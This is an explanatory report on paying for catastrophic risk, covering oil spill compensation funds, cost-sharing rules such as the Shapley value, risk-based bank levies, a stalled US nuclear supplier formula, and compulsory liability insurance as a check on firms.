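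Receivers in India took in 17 percent of the oil in 2024, and those in Japan and South Korea took in about 10 percent each. In 38 member countries, including Trinidad and Tobago, nobody received enough oil to have to contribute. The system depends on honest reporting, but 30 members had reports outstanding at the end of 2025, including the Dominican Republic, whose reports had been outstanding for 26 years. The Fund can withhold payments to a government that falls two years behind, but not payments to its fishermen. Since 2023, the Fund has also been able to send invoices based on its own estimates.

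### The Prestige

In November 2002 the tanker *Prestige* broke up and sank off Spain. It spilled about 63,200 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, which reached Spain, France and Portugal. By September 2005 the Spanish government had claimed €662.5 million. The Fund's director had assessed the admissible damage in Spain at €303 million or more, and the Fund had paid the government €57.6 million, according to an IOPC Funds report to its executive committee.

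The courts took much longer. Spain's Supreme Court found the ship's master criminally liable in 2016 and set the damages in 2018. The sums below come from a summary of the case by IOPC Funds (2022).

| *Prestige* | Million euros |
|---|---|
| Pollution damage awarded | 885.0 |
| Environmental and moral damage awarded, which the Fund does not cover | 554.1 |
| Paid by the shipowner's insurer | 22.8 |
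| Available from the 1992 Fund | 148.7 |
| Total available from both layers | 171.5 |

The Fund calculated that each claimant in the Spanish case should receive 15.22 percent, and a Spanish court ordered the distribution in November 2019, seventeen years after the spill. Some claimants in France received 30 percent because the French government agreed to be paid last.

A lower ceiling of SDR 135 million applied to the *Prestige* spill because it happened before the limits rose in 2003. Today a country covered by all three layers could collect about $1 billion, roughly what the court awarded for the spill's pollution damage. Most environmental damage would still go uncompensated, because the treaties cover the reasonable cost of restoring a polluted coast but not the value of the natural environment that the spill destroyed.

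The shipowner's side paid 2.6 percent of the pollution damage. The Supreme Court had ruled that the owner could not rely on its liability cap and that the insurer was liable up to its policy limit of $1 billion, but the 2022 summary lists only one payment from the insurer, the original €22.8 million. Oil receivers paid far more, with the Fund levying £119 million on them between 2004 and 2014. A company that had received 10 million tonnes in 2001 paid about £876,000, regardless of how carefully it had chosen its own ships.

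The Fund is trying to recover some of this cost by suing the American Bureau of Shipping, whose carelessness may have contributed to the spill. The bureau had inspected the *Prestige* and certified it as fit for sea. A US appeals court rejected a similar claim by Spain in 2012 for lack of evidence that the bureau had been reckless. Comité Maritime International's *The IOPC Funds* reports that the Fund's case in France was still going in 2025, with the bureau claiming sovereign immunity.

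### A spill that the Fund would not cover

On June 30, 2026, the *Caroline Bezengi*, a 25-year-old tanker carrying about 800,000 barrels of Russian oil, ran aground off Oman. It had no recognized Western insurer and belonged to the "shadow fleet" of tankers that carry sanctioned oil, often with doubtful ownership and insurance. The second layer exists partly for such ships, but the IOPC Funds told Reuters that they would not help with cleanup costs because the incident was being treated as an "act of war" (MarineLink's *Oil Spill From Sanctioned Tanker Reaches Oman Coastline* (2026)).

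The ship had reported trouble off Yemen three weeks earlier, after an apparent explosion, and nobody has claimed an attack. Two days after the Funds' answer, Tabrizy, Cartier and Saul (2026) wrote in *Two Slicks Appear in Gulf as Huge Oil Spill off Oman* that the incident had not been linked to the Iran war, though the tanker had also sailed through the Black Sea, where Ukraine has attacked Russian oil shipments. The treaty requires the Fund to prove that an act of war caused the damage. Thomas Karat (2026) reports in *Nobody's Oil*, an opinion newsletter, that the Fund has published no reasoned decision and that Oman is itself paying for the work on its shoreline.

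If an unexplained explosion is enough to trigger the exclusion, the Fund offers much less protection against the shadow fleet than its rules appear to provide. If not, oil receivers elsewhere could face large bills for ships that evade the insurance rules. Member governments had already raised the concern about oil receivers in November 2025, according to Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*.

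### The American fund and its expired tax

The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for federal work on oil spills and for some of the damage the spills cause. The Coast Guard can use it immediately, before fault is established, and bill the spiller later. Victims normally ask the spiller for compensation first. If the spiller refuses or does not settle within 90 days, victims can claim from the fund, which then seeks to recover the money from the spiller.

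Spillers are strictly liable in the United States too, but as under the tanker treaties, their liability usually has a limit.

Congress created the fund in 1986 but gave it no source of money until the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which introduced a tax of 5 cents a barrel (Plummer 2010, *Who Should Pay for the Gulf Oil Spill*). The tax applied to domestic crude oil and imported petroleum products, later rose to 9 cents, and expired on December 31, 2025. The IRS, the US tax agency, confirmed in January 2026 that oil companies now owe only a separate tax of 18 cents a barrel for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. Congress had not renewed the spill tax by June 2026, according to the accountants' magazine The Tax Adviser.

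The tax had lapsed twice before, from 1994 to 2006 and from 2018 to 2020, so it has been off for more than a third of its life. The fund probably has enough money without it for now. Its balance grew from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion in 2024, mostly through the tax, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). Letting the tax lapse when the balance is high makes sense if the tax is a way to save for future bills, but not if it is supposed to be a price for risk, since a barrel was no less likely to spill in January 2026 than in December 2025.

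At 9 cents a barrel, the American tax came to about 66 cents a tonne, roughly twenty times the international levies due in March 2026. Much of the difference is because the United States built up a reserve before it knew what it would need, while the international Fund sends most of its bills after a spill.

### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* killed 11 workers and left a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico leaking for 87 days. A federal court later found that 3.19 million barrels of oil had reached the sea. Under the 1990 Act, the operator of an offshore well had to pay the whole cost of removing the oil but no more than $75 million for other damage, such as lost fishing income or harm to wildlife.

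BP announced that it would not rely on the limit. In June 2010 it agreed with the White House to put $20 billion into a trust for claims, and its total bill eventually passed $60 billion, including cleanup and fines that the limit had never covered. BP gave up less than this suggests, because the limit does not apply to a company that was grossly negligent or broke federal safety rules, and in 2014 a court found that BP had been grossly negligent. BP was also under intense political pressure and wanted to keep drilling in American waters.

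The trust fund played a much smaller part. It advanced money to federal agencies for the response and for assessing the environmental damage, and BP repaid what the government billed. The fund could spend no more than $1 billion on one incident, and each dollar counted toward that limit even after BP repaid it. BP's own trust handled claims from the fishermen and hotel owners.

If a small driller had caused the same spill and gone bankrupt, the trust fund would have been the main source of money. Victims and federal agencies would have competed for the same $1 billion, while the spill cost BP more than sixty times that amount. The Interior Department has since raised the $75 million limit to about $168 million to keep up with inflation, but the higher limit would not have made much difference.

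### What a tonne of oil measures

The oil schemes charge their payers for quite different things.

| Who pays | What sets the amount | What the payer saves by being careful |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner and its insurer | Damage from its own spill, up to a cap based on ship size | Its losses below the cap |
| Receiver of oil, international Fund | Tonnes it received in the year before somebody's spill | Almost nothing |
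| Oil company, US tax | Barrels it refined or imported | Nothing |
| Spiller in the United States | Cleanup costs, plus damage up to a limit | Cleanup costs and its losses below the limit |

The tonnage of oil each company receives is a good basis for dividing the cost of spills. These companies benefit from the trade, regulators can measure what they receive, and refiners usually have more money than the owner of a single old tanker. The international levy also roughly follows risk. It applies only to the kinds of oil that do lasting damage, and it counts oil each time a ship delivers it, so a cargo that makes two sea voyages incurs the levy twice.

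But the levy barely depends on what a receiver does to prevent spills. If the *Caroline Bezengi* had reached India, the receiver of its oil would have owed the same amount per tonne as a neighbor whose oil came on a new, well-insured ship. If a company with 1 percent of the world's contributing oil hired better tankers and so reduced the Fund's expected payments by £1 million a year, it would save only £10,000 of that. An American nuclear operator also gets only a small share of what its precautions save the pool, but it has the added incentive of protecting its own reactor.

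The American tax is an even cruder measure of spill risk. The tax on a barrel piped from an inland well to a refinery was 9 cents, the same as on a barrel from a deepwater well. The tax did nothing to make BP more careful in 2010, because a safer well would have produced just as many taxable barrels.

### Why tanker spills became rarer

Large tanker spills have nevertheless become much less common. Spills of more than 700 tonnes averaged about 25 a year in the 1970s, 9 in the 1980s, 8 in the 1990s, 3 in the 2000s and 2 in the 2010s, according to ITOPF, an organization that advises shipowners on spills.

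Most of the decline came before governments required double hulls, which put a second wall between the oil and the sea. The United States first required them for new tankers in 1990, and international rules followed a few years later. The timing fits the liability treaties better, since strict liability took effect in 1975 and the first international fund opened in 1978. But new international rules on tanker design and equipment arrived in the same period, and ships carried less oil in the early 1980s, so the timing alone is little help in judging which of these mattered.

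The evidence on double hulls is better for later years. Yip, Talley and Jin (2011), in *The Effectiveness of Double Hulls in Reducing Vessel-Accident Oil Spillage*, used US accident records to estimate that a double hull reduces the average spill by 62 percent in tanker accidents and 20 percent in tank barge accidents. This reduction in spill size does not explain why accidents became rarer.

No comparable estimate isolates the effect of liability. The 1990 Act introduced tougher liability and double hulls together, so comparing American spills before and after it cannot separate their effects. The international rules give some reason to doubt that liability does much to prevent the largest spills. An owner who expects to pay 2.6 percent of the damage from a disaster like the *Prestige* has little financial reason to prevent one, and the insurer has little more. Liability probably does more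 to prevent small spills, where the owner's side pays the full cost. Most of the reduction in the largest spills seems likely to have come from technical rules and inspections.

### A high limit with a tax above it

In *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes*, written after the *Deepwater Horizon* spill, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011) proposed charging drillers for the whole risk they create. The well's operator would be the only firm responsible. It would be strictly liable up to the limit of its own resources and insurance, and would have to show before drilling that it could pay a substantial amount. It would also pay an annual tax equal to the coming year's expected damage costs beyond that limit.

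Let D be the damage the well does in a year and L the most the operator can pay. The operator pays a tax in advance equal to the expected value of any damage above L. After an accident, it pays the smaller of D and L. Damage up to L and damage above L add up to D, so the operator's expected cost equals the expected damage.

Suppose a well has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $10 billion spill and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $60 billion spill, and the operator can pay $20 billion. The expected loss is $16 million a year.

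| Expected cost to the operator per year | $10 billion spill | $60 billion spill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability up to $20 billion | $10 million | $2 million | $12 million |
| Tax on damage above $20 billion | $0 | $4 million | $4 million |

If better equipment halves both chances, the operator saves $8 million a year, the same amount society saves. If damages were capped at $75 million and there were no tax, the operator would save about $41,000, not counting cleanup costs.

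Making one firm responsible also avoids disputes over blame when several firms contributed to a spill. BP, the rig's owner and the contractor that cemented the well blamed one another for years. Under the proposal, the operator would settle how to divide responsibility in its contracts before drilling. Viscusi and Zeckhauser expect it to arrange for its partners to reimburse it after an accident. The operator would have a reason to choose careful partners, or to charge careless ones more.

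The tax is the hard part to set because it covers the accidents about which there is least evidence. If the true chance of the $60 billion spill were 1 in 1,000, the correct tax would be $40 million instead of $4 million, and many years without a spill would not reveal the mistake. A higher first tier leaves less to estimate but keeps out more of the smaller companies.

The incentive does not depend entirely on getting the tax right. If the government charged every driller a flat $4 million, the operator with better equipment would lose its tax saving but would still save $6 million of the $8 million through its lower expected liability. A flat charge weakens the incentive much less when the company paying it also has $20 billion of its own at stake.

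## Scaling each party's charge to the risk it creates

Viscusi and Zeckhauser's tax is simple to allocate because one operator is responsible for each well. When several firms contribute to the same danger, a regulator has to divide the expected loss among them. Its method determines how much money it collects and how much each firm gains by being careful.

### Four rules for dividing one loss

Suppose two firms are developing a technology that could cause a $100 billion disaster. Either firm alone would take its time and create a 1 percent chance of disaster each year. If both develop it, they race and cut corners, and the chance rises to 4 percent. The expected loss is therefore $1 billion a year with one firm and $4 billion with two.

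Let v(S) be the expected yearly loss when only the firms in group S are active, and let N be the group of all n firms. Four rules for setting firm i's charge are:

| Rule | Firm i's charge |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | v(N) / n |
| Shares by activity | v(N) × aᵢ / Σaⱼ, where aᵢ is the firm's sales, output or size |
| Marginal contribution | v(N) − v(N without i) |
| Shapley value | The average of v(S with i) − v(S) over every order in which the firms could join |

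The American nuclear pool charges an equal share for each reactor. The international oil spill funds charge by activity, measured in tonnes of oil, while California's wildfire fund charges each of its three utilities a fixed percentage of the total.

In full, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every group S that leaves out firm i, and |S| is the number of firms in the group. The first bracket is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the firms in S arrive before i.

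In the example, each firm's marginal contribution is $3 billion, because the expected loss would fall from $4 billion to $1 billion if it left. Charging both firms that amount raises $6 billion, which is $2 billion more than the expected loss. If the regulator instead charges each firm for the risk it would create alone, it collects $1 billion from each firm and misses the $2 billion of expected loss that comes from racing. The Shapley value averages what each firm adds over the two orders in which they could join. The first firm to join adds $1 billion and the second adds $3 billion, so each pays $2 billion and the total equals the $4 billion expected loss.

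Equal shares would also come to $2 billion each, but only because the firms are identical. Suppose instead that firm B is more reckless and would create a 2 percent risk alone, while firm A would still create a 1 percent risk alone and the two together would still create a 4 percent risk. Firm A is larger, with three-quarters of the staff.

| Yearly charge in billions | Firm A | Firm B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
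| Equal shares | $2.0 | $2.0 | $4.0 |
| Shares by activity (staff) | $3.0 | $1.0 | $4.0 |
| Risk created alone | $1.0 | $2.0 | $3.0 |
| Marginal contribution | $2.0 | $3.0 | $5.0 |
| Shapley value | $1.5 | $2.5 | $4.0 |

Charging by staff gives the larger bill to the safer firm.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced his rule in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953). He proved that it is the only rule with four properties: the shares add up to the total, firms that contribute identically pay the same, a firm that adds nothing pays nothing, and the charges for two separate risks add up to the charge for both combined. These properties make the rule an attractive way to divide a charge fairly, but none concerns incentives.

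### Why the right incentive can leave the budget unbalanced

If one of the two identical firms spent $700 million a year on slower, more thorough testing, the joint risk would fall from 4 percent to 3 percent, while the risk from each firm alone would stay at 1 percent. The testing would be worth doing because it would save $1 billion a year in expected harm. Under the Shapley value, the firm's charge would fall only from $2 billion to $1.5 billion, because its rival would receive the other half of the saving, so the firm would not pay for the testing. Under the marginal rule, its charge would fall from $3 billion to $2 billion, so it would.

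The choice of rule also affects how many firms develop the technology. If it is worth $2.5 billion a year to each firm and nothing to anyone else, the best outcome is for only one firm to develop it, which yields a net gain of $1.5 billion, compared with $1 billion if both do. Under the Shapley value, both would stay, because each would gain $500 million after paying its charge. Under the marginal rule, each would lose $500 million while both were active, so one would leave and the other's charge would fall to $1 billion.

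The marginal rule works because a firm pays the whole expected loss minus an amount it cannot influence, the loss that would occur without it. A regulator could instead subtract another fixed amount, such as $2 billion. Each firm would then pay $2 billion today, and the budget would balance. But if one firm adopted the testing, the expected loss would fall to $3 billion and each firm would pay $1 billion, so the regulator would collect $1 billion less than the expected loss.

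When the payments of two or more firms always add up to the expected loss, no choice of amounts can give every firm the right incentive to take precautions. Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), for partners who share what they produce together and cannot observe one another's effort. The argument carries over to losses. When one firm's precaution lowers the expected loss by a dollar, total payments also fall by a dollar, so n firms save an average of 1/n dollars each. For every firm to have the right incentive, each must save the full dollar, which would require total payments to fall by n dollars.

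Holmström's solution is to have an outsider absorb the difference. In the racing example, the outsider could be a government that keeps the extra $2 billion. It could spend the money on almost anything, but it could not refund half to each firm, because the refund would shrink whenever a firm became safer.

Sometimes the outsider has to add money instead. Suppose two firms are each about to publish the same dangerous recipe, and the chance of disaster is 1 percent whether one or both publish. Each firm's marginal contribution is zero, so marginal charges would raise nothing toward the expected loss of $1 billion. Under the Shapley value, each firm would pay $500 million. The marginal rule correctly reflects that neither firm would reduce the risk by withdrawing alone, but it gives them no reason to withdraw together, which would remove the danger.

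Holmström's result applies when payments depend only on what the firms do jointly. If a regulator can observe each firm's own precautions, it can fine a careless firm for the risk it adds and credit the fine to the others, which keeps the budget balanced. This can resolve the conflict, but information about individual firms is difficult to collect.

### Very small contributions

Now suppose that 10,000 parties each add a one-in-a-million chance per year of the $100 billion disaster. Each creates an expected loss of

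0.000001 × $100 billion = $100,000.

If 10,000 parties each add a one-in-a-million chance of a $100 billion disaster, regardless of who else is active, together they create a 1 percent chance of disaster and an expected loss of $1 billion. The marginal and Shapley rules both charge each party $100,000, and the charges add up to the expected loss. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 0.995 percent and the expected loss $995 million, so overlap makes little difference here.

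Lawsuits would be of little use against parties like these, but most businesses could pay $100,000 a year. They would also have some reason to reduce the risk if doing so lowered the charge.

A regulator should decide whether to exempt small contributors by comparing each charge with the cost of collecting it. Suppose 10,000 parties owe $1 billion in total, and each owes less than $1 million. A rule that exempted everyone who owed less than $1 million would collect nothing. If it cost $10,000 to assess and bill each party, the regulator would spend $100 million to collect the $1 billion. If it cost $200,000, the regulator would spend $2 billion, so it would do better to use a flat fee or charge a few large suppliers further up the chain.

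The regulator could never confirm an estimated one-in-a-million annual risk by watching one party, since even all 10,000 parties together would cause only about one disaster a century. The regulator would instead have to measure something visible, such as output, and multiply it by an estimated average risk, so a tenfold error in that average would make every bill wrong by a factor of ten. The arithmetic therefore shows only that small shares of the risk can be worth charging for.

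### What banks pay

Banks fail often enough that regulators have built working formulas for setting risk-based charges. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which protects depositors at American banks, charged all banks the same basic rate per dollar of deposits from the 1930s until 1993, regardless of how much risk they took. After a wave of failures, Congress ordered the agency in 1991 to scale its charges to risk.

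Each bank now pays a percentage of its average assets minus its average tangible equity, which is roughly the amount it has borrowed. Under the schedule that took effect in January 2023, the initial annual rate ranges from 5 to 32 basis points (hundredths of a percent). A bank with $100 billion in assets and $10 billion in tangible equity would owe between $45 million and $288 million a year before further adjustments.

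For most banks with at least $10 billion in assets, the FDIC calculates a score between 30 and 90. It begins with a performance score, in which supervisors' confidential ratings count for 30 percent, the bank's ability to withstand losses on its assets for 50 percent, and its ability to withstand a loss of funding for 20 percent. The FDIC multiplies the result by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 for how costly the bank's failure would be, and can then adjust it by up to 15 points. The initial rate in basis points is

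5 + 27 × [1.4245 × (score/100)³ − 0.0385].

A bank with a score of 30 pays 5 basis points, one with a score of 60 pays about 12, and one with a score of 90 pays 32. Because the formula cubes the score, each extra point adds more to the charge for a bank that is already risky.

Europe's Single Resolution Fund, which helps pay for dealing with large failing banks in the euro area, starts with the total it wants to raise. Bank i's contribution is

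T × BᵢRᵢ / ΣBⱼRⱼ,

where T is the year's target, B is the bank's liabilities minus its own funds and insured deposits, and R is a risk multiplier between 0.8 and 1.5. Four groups of indicators determine the multiplier: the bank's risk exposure (50 percent), the stability of its funding (20 percent), its importance to the financial system (10 percent), and other risks such as trading and complexity (20 percent). The smallest banks pay lump sums of €1,000 to €50,000, so they contribute without having to go through the full calculation.

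The riskiest bank therefore pays less than twice as much per euro of liabilities as the safest, while the FDIC's highest initial rate is 6.4 times its lowest. The European Commission chose the narrower range, and real differences in risk may be larger. Because the European total is fixed in advance, when one bank becomes safer the others pay more, even though the system as a whole is less risky.

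Both funds have stopped charging for risk when they had enough money. Between 1997 and 2006, more than 90 percent of American banks paid nothing for deposit insurance, because Congress had barred the FDIC from charging healthy banks while its fund was above a target. The European fund reached its target of about €78 billion at the end of 2023 and collected no regular contributions in 2024 or 2025. Like the lapsed American oil tax, a charge of zero gave the banks no reason to reduce risk.

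### Dividing the risk of a financial crisis

These levies mostly price a bank's own weaknesses, but the worst losses occur when many banks fail together. *Measuring Systemic Risk* (Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues, 2017) proposed a tax with two parts. One covers the expected cost of the debts the government would guarantee if the bank failed. The other covers the bank's share of the expected cost of a crisis to the wider economy. That share depends on how short of capital the bank would be when the whole system was short.

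To estimate that shortage, they measured how far a firm's share price fell, on average, on the market's worst 5 percent of days. Financial firms with larger average falls in the year before the 2007–2008 crisis tended to lose more during it. The measure is easy to calculate because it needs only share prices, but it assumes that how a firm does on moderately bad days shows how it will do in a disaster.

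In this case, the shares always add up to the total. If one bank would lose $3 billion in a typical bad episode and another would lose $7 billion, the system would lose $10 billion. But this method assigns each loss to the bank that suffers it. If the first bank's collapse caused most of the second bank's losses, the first would still be assigned only $3 billion. The method is also of little use for a disaster that mostly harms outsiders, because the losses of the party that caused it are a poor measure of the harm to others.

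In *Attributing Systemic Risk to Individual Institutions* (2010), Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis used the Shapley value to divide a banking system's risk among its banks. They estimated the risk of every possible subset of banks and averaged what each bank added. The shares sum to the risk of the whole system, whichever standard risk measure the regulator uses. In their constructed examples, a bank's share depended on its size, its chance of failing and its exposure to shocks that hit all banks at once. These factors reinforced one another, so a bank twice as large could contribute more than twice as much risk.

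The calculation needs a model of the entire system, because nobody can observe how five banks would behave if the other fifteen did not exist. Twenty banks form more than a million possible subsets. A computer can handle the arithmetic, but the accuracy of the result depends on the model's assumptions about how banks affect one another. For the two racing firms, a regulator would similarly have to estimate how carefully each would work without a rival.

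### A risk formula for nuclear suppliers

The US Department of Energy has spent more than a decade trying to divide a much smaller bill. Under the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, adopted in 1997, a country that has a nuclear accident must make at least 300 million special drawing rights available to victims. If that is not enough, the other members contribute to an international fund, mostly in proportion to their reactor capacity.

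Congress decided in 2007 that American nuclear suppliers should pay the US contribution for foreign accidents in return for the treaty's protection from potentially unlimited liability abroad. Section 934 of that year's energy act, which is in the U.S. Code as *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage contingent cost allocation*, calls for a retrospective premium that divides the cost among suppliers "equitably, on the basis of risk".

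The law gave the department three years to write a formula. It listed six kinds of risk factor to consider:

- the nature and purpose of the goods and services
- their quantity
- the hazard if they failed
- the hazards of the plant that received them
- the legal, regulatory and financial system around that plant
- the hazards of particular kinds of transport

The department asked for comments in July 2010, five months before its deadline, and published two possible formulas four years later. According to the Federal Register's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage Contingent Cost Allocation* (2014), the United States would owe about $69 million for an accident if the treaty had six members, and about $155 million if all 30 countries with nuclear power joined.

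Under the first formula, a supplier's premium would be

C × (2A + B) / Σ(2A + B),

where C is the American contribution, A is the value of the supplier's exports of the most safety-critical items since 1960, and B is the value of its less critical exports since 2008. In the department's illustration, a company has exported $4 million of the first kind and $2 million of the second, which gives it a risk exposure of $10 million. If all suppliers together have an exposure of $500 million, it owes 2 percent of a $150 million contribution, or $3 million.

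The second formula would first divide the bill among four parts of the industry. Lead suppliers of whole facilities would pay 50 percent, makers of equipment and technology 25 percent, suppliers and transporters of nuclear material 15 percent, and service companies 10 percent. The department would then divide each part's share among its members. If all lead suppliers together had 50 points, a company with two points for having built one reactor would pay 4 percent of their $75 million, again $3 million.

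Both formulas allocate shares by activity, with a rough adjustment for risk. Neither estimates the chance that a particular product would cause an accident. The weights also do not reflect differences between countries, although Congress had listed a plant's legal and regulatory surroundings as a factor. The department based the weights and percentages on its own "experience and expertise", after companies it had asked for specific figures were reluctant to supply any.

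A safer product would not reduce a supplier's premium under either formula. A manufacturer that improved a pump and charged more for it would owe more under the first formula. A charge based on sales from the 1960s may be fair, but it cannot make anyone more careful about those sales now.

### The suppliers' objections

The industry supported the treaty but objected to almost every part of the formula. The Contractors International Group on Nuclear Liability (2015), whose seven members included Westinghouse and Bechtel, called the weights arbitrary. It wanted the department to study which failures could cause the worst accidents and to weight products by the likelihood and consequences of those failures. It also cited a Senate committee's warning that a nuclear product's price is not necessarily related to its hazard.

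These criticisms are sound, but they would apply to almost any formula for accidents this rare. The contractors' group suggested asking experts to rank types of nuclear installation by risk, then dividing each category's share among its suppliers. It said the department could base this division on revenue, the kind of measure the group had criticized, if comparing the risks of individual products proved too complex.

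The group also disputed the department's estimate that a company would need 100 hours and $32,000 to assemble its first report, including sales as far back as 1960. It said no company could search 55 years of records with so little time and money, and wanted to count only exports since 2008. The department had argued that a 2008 cutoff would put most of the burden on recent exporters with little connection to the older plants where an accident might happen.

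Suppliers also wanted to know the most they could owe. The insurance broker Marsh (2015) argued that companies could not insure against the charges without certainty about their amount and timing. It also doubted that the department could protect confidential business data from disclosure or hacking.

Among other options, the department had suggested capping each supplier's payment at $25 million, while the contractors' group wanted a $5 million cap. The group reported that the department expected about 25 suppliers to pay. At $5 million each, 25 suppliers would pay $125 million, which would not cover a $150 million contribution. The group's answer was to include many more companies, perhaps hundreds, and it pointed out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's vendor inspection program covered about 600.

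A cap could not be absolute, because the law requires suppliers to cover the full American contribution. Under the proposal, suppliers below the cap would make up any shortfall. If every supplier reached the cap without covering the contribution, all of them would pay more. The Department of Energy's *Section 934 Report* (2018) noted that capping one supplier's payment raises what the others owe.

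The group complained more broadly that other governments did not pass this cost on to their suppliers. It feared that American companies would lose orders or stop exporting, which would increase the burden on those that stayed. It also objected that a company might have to pay for an accident in a country where it had never sold anything. Pooling works that way, but the objection is fair because Congress wanted to base the charge on risk.

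### No formula after the deadline

In August 2016 the department proposed a form to collect the missing data, partly to support a model that the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, had recommended. Companies questioned whether the information was relevant and how much work providing it would take. Some said a fair and simple rule might be impossible.

In its 2018 report to Congress, the Department of Energy put the form on hold and said it would look for data elsewhere. It planned to publish a revised proposal and did not ask Congress to change the law. The department's web page on the rule lists nothing after that report. In February 2025, more than 14 years after the deadline, the Congressional Research Service described the formula as still under development.

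The United States is still promoting the treaty. A program in the December 2025 defense act encourages countries new to nuclear power to join it, according to Morgan Lewis' *National Defense Authorization Act for FY 2026 Creates Holistic Strategy to Support* (2025). More members would mean more plants whose accidents could trigger an American payment. If an accident triggered one before the department finished its formula, the government would owe the money without an agreed way to bill suppliers.

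Although Congress had told suppliers to pay and allowed penalties of up to twice the amount due, the department failed because it lacked a reliable list of payers, their sales records, and evidence connecting those sales to accidents. The FDIC has the equivalent of all three for banks, because examiners inspect them, they file reports every quarter, and hundreds have failed. Nuclear suppliers also lose nothing from delay, so they have little reason to help complete the formula.

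### How payers change the measure

When a charge depends on a number, payers can try to change the number without changing the risk. Regulators score the largest banks on their importance to the financial system, and a higher score can force a bank to hold more capital. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2019) found that European banks in this group lowered their scores relative to other banks at the end of the year, when regulators took the measurement. The FDIC makes this harder by using average balances, since a bank would have to shrink for much of the quarter to reduce its bill.

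A charge based on past data prevents such maneuvers, but there can still be disputes over what the data were. After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in 2023, the FDIC set a special charge to recover an estimated $16.3 billion. It based each bank's charge on the uninsured deposits the bank held at the end of 2022. In July 2023 it warned that some banks had reported these deposits incorrectly, for example by leaving out deposits backed with collateral. Such omissions would have lowered the banks' charges, whether or not the banks intended that.

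Formulas that compare payers with one another are also hard to check. A European bank cannot verify its contribution without information about its competitors, much of which is confidential. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a German bank's contribution for 2017 because the authorities had not explained it adequately. The court allowed the authorities to keep individual banks' data secret but required them to disclose more in summary or anonymous form.

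Companies could also use exemptions and corporate structure to lower their charges. A large nuclear supplier might divide its exports among subsidiaries that each qualify as small, so the contractors' group recommended denying the exemption to subsidiaries of larger companies. It also noted that the proposal left unclear whether sales by foreign subsidiaries would count. If they did not, a company could owe less by supplying the same reactor through a foreign subsidiary.

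A risk charge may rightly encourage companies to leave a dangerous business. But if an American company turns down an order for a reactor part and a foreign rival that pays no such charge supplies it instead, the pool loses a contributor and the reactor is no safer. A regulator with authority over the buyer can reduce this problem by charging for the part wherever it comes from.

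## Compulsory insurance and whether insurers reduce harm

A government can require firms to buy liability insurance and let insurers set the price, rather than writing a risk formula itself. An insurer that charges too little loses its own money when claims arrive, whereas officials who misjudge a risk don't lose theirs. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, note that government regulators' pay doesn't depend on their performance and that they usually know no more than anyone else about the firms they regulate.

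### What a duty to insure changes

Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) describes insurance as replacing a very uncertain later cost, which a firm may never have to pay, with a very certain present one, the annual premium. He thinks this matters most in a race, because the leading company is likely to be one that underestimates the danger. Insurance would make that company pay a premium based on someone else's estimate of the danger.

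The law has to require the insurance because judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy it. The firm in the earlier example has $2 billion in assets and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm, and it could halve that risk by spending $10 million a year. In the table, the insurer charges only what it expects to pay in claims.

| Cover the firm must buy | Yearly premium | Precaution saves the firm, if the premium follows risk | Precaution saves the firm, if the premium is flat |
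|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| $2 billion | $2 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| $20 billion | $20 million | $11 million | $1 million |
| $200 billion | $200 million | $100 million | $0 |

With $20 billion of cover the precaution just pays for itself, but only if the insurer notices it and lowers the premium.

Insurance creates more moral hazard for accidents that the firm could have paid for itself. If the firm caused $1 billion of harm, any of these policies would cover the full amount. According to Trout, Weil would prefer insurance that pays only after the firm has used up its own assets, which would preserve the firm's incentive to avoid smaller accidents.

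### The insurer's tools

Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven ways insurers influence their customers: pricing, choosing whom to cover, drafting contracts, handling claims, giving safety advice, research, and dealing with regulators.

Pricing works best when the insurer can see how its customers behave. Some American car insurers may give drivers a discount if they agree to electronic monitoring. According to Trout, Jin and Vasserman found that the drivers who agreed were already safer than others and then became 30 percent safer.

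Inspections help an insurer set the price and can also show the customer what to fix. American states made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, according to Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), though better machinery contributed to the fall.

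An insurer can also make a precaution a condition of cover. Insurers that cover cyberattacks, for example, often require multi-factor authentication, which makes users prove their identity in a second way when they log in. To require a precaution, an insurer needs to know only that it is worth having, not exactly how much it reduces the risk.

A deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays, leaves the customer some reason to be careful. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who doubt that insurers make people safer, object that a deductible is simply an absence of insurance. They have a point, but a small deductible can change behavior more than its size suggests and may still leave the customer able to afford a large accident.

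Research tends to require cooperation among insurers, because one insurer's discoveries also help its rivals. Fire insurers backed the electrical testing bureau, founded in 1894, that became Underwriters Laboratories. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades.

Finally, an insurer can refuse to cover a firm. The firm can carry on uninsured if insurance is voluntary, but if it is compulsory and no other insurer will accept the firm, the firm has to close or change its practices. The insurer then has much the same power as a licensing agency.

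### When insurance lowers harm overall

Trout's framework, published in December 2025, compares the good these tools do with the carelessness that insurance encourages. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up that would gain from a larger market. He completed the research before he joined, and the company did not fund it.

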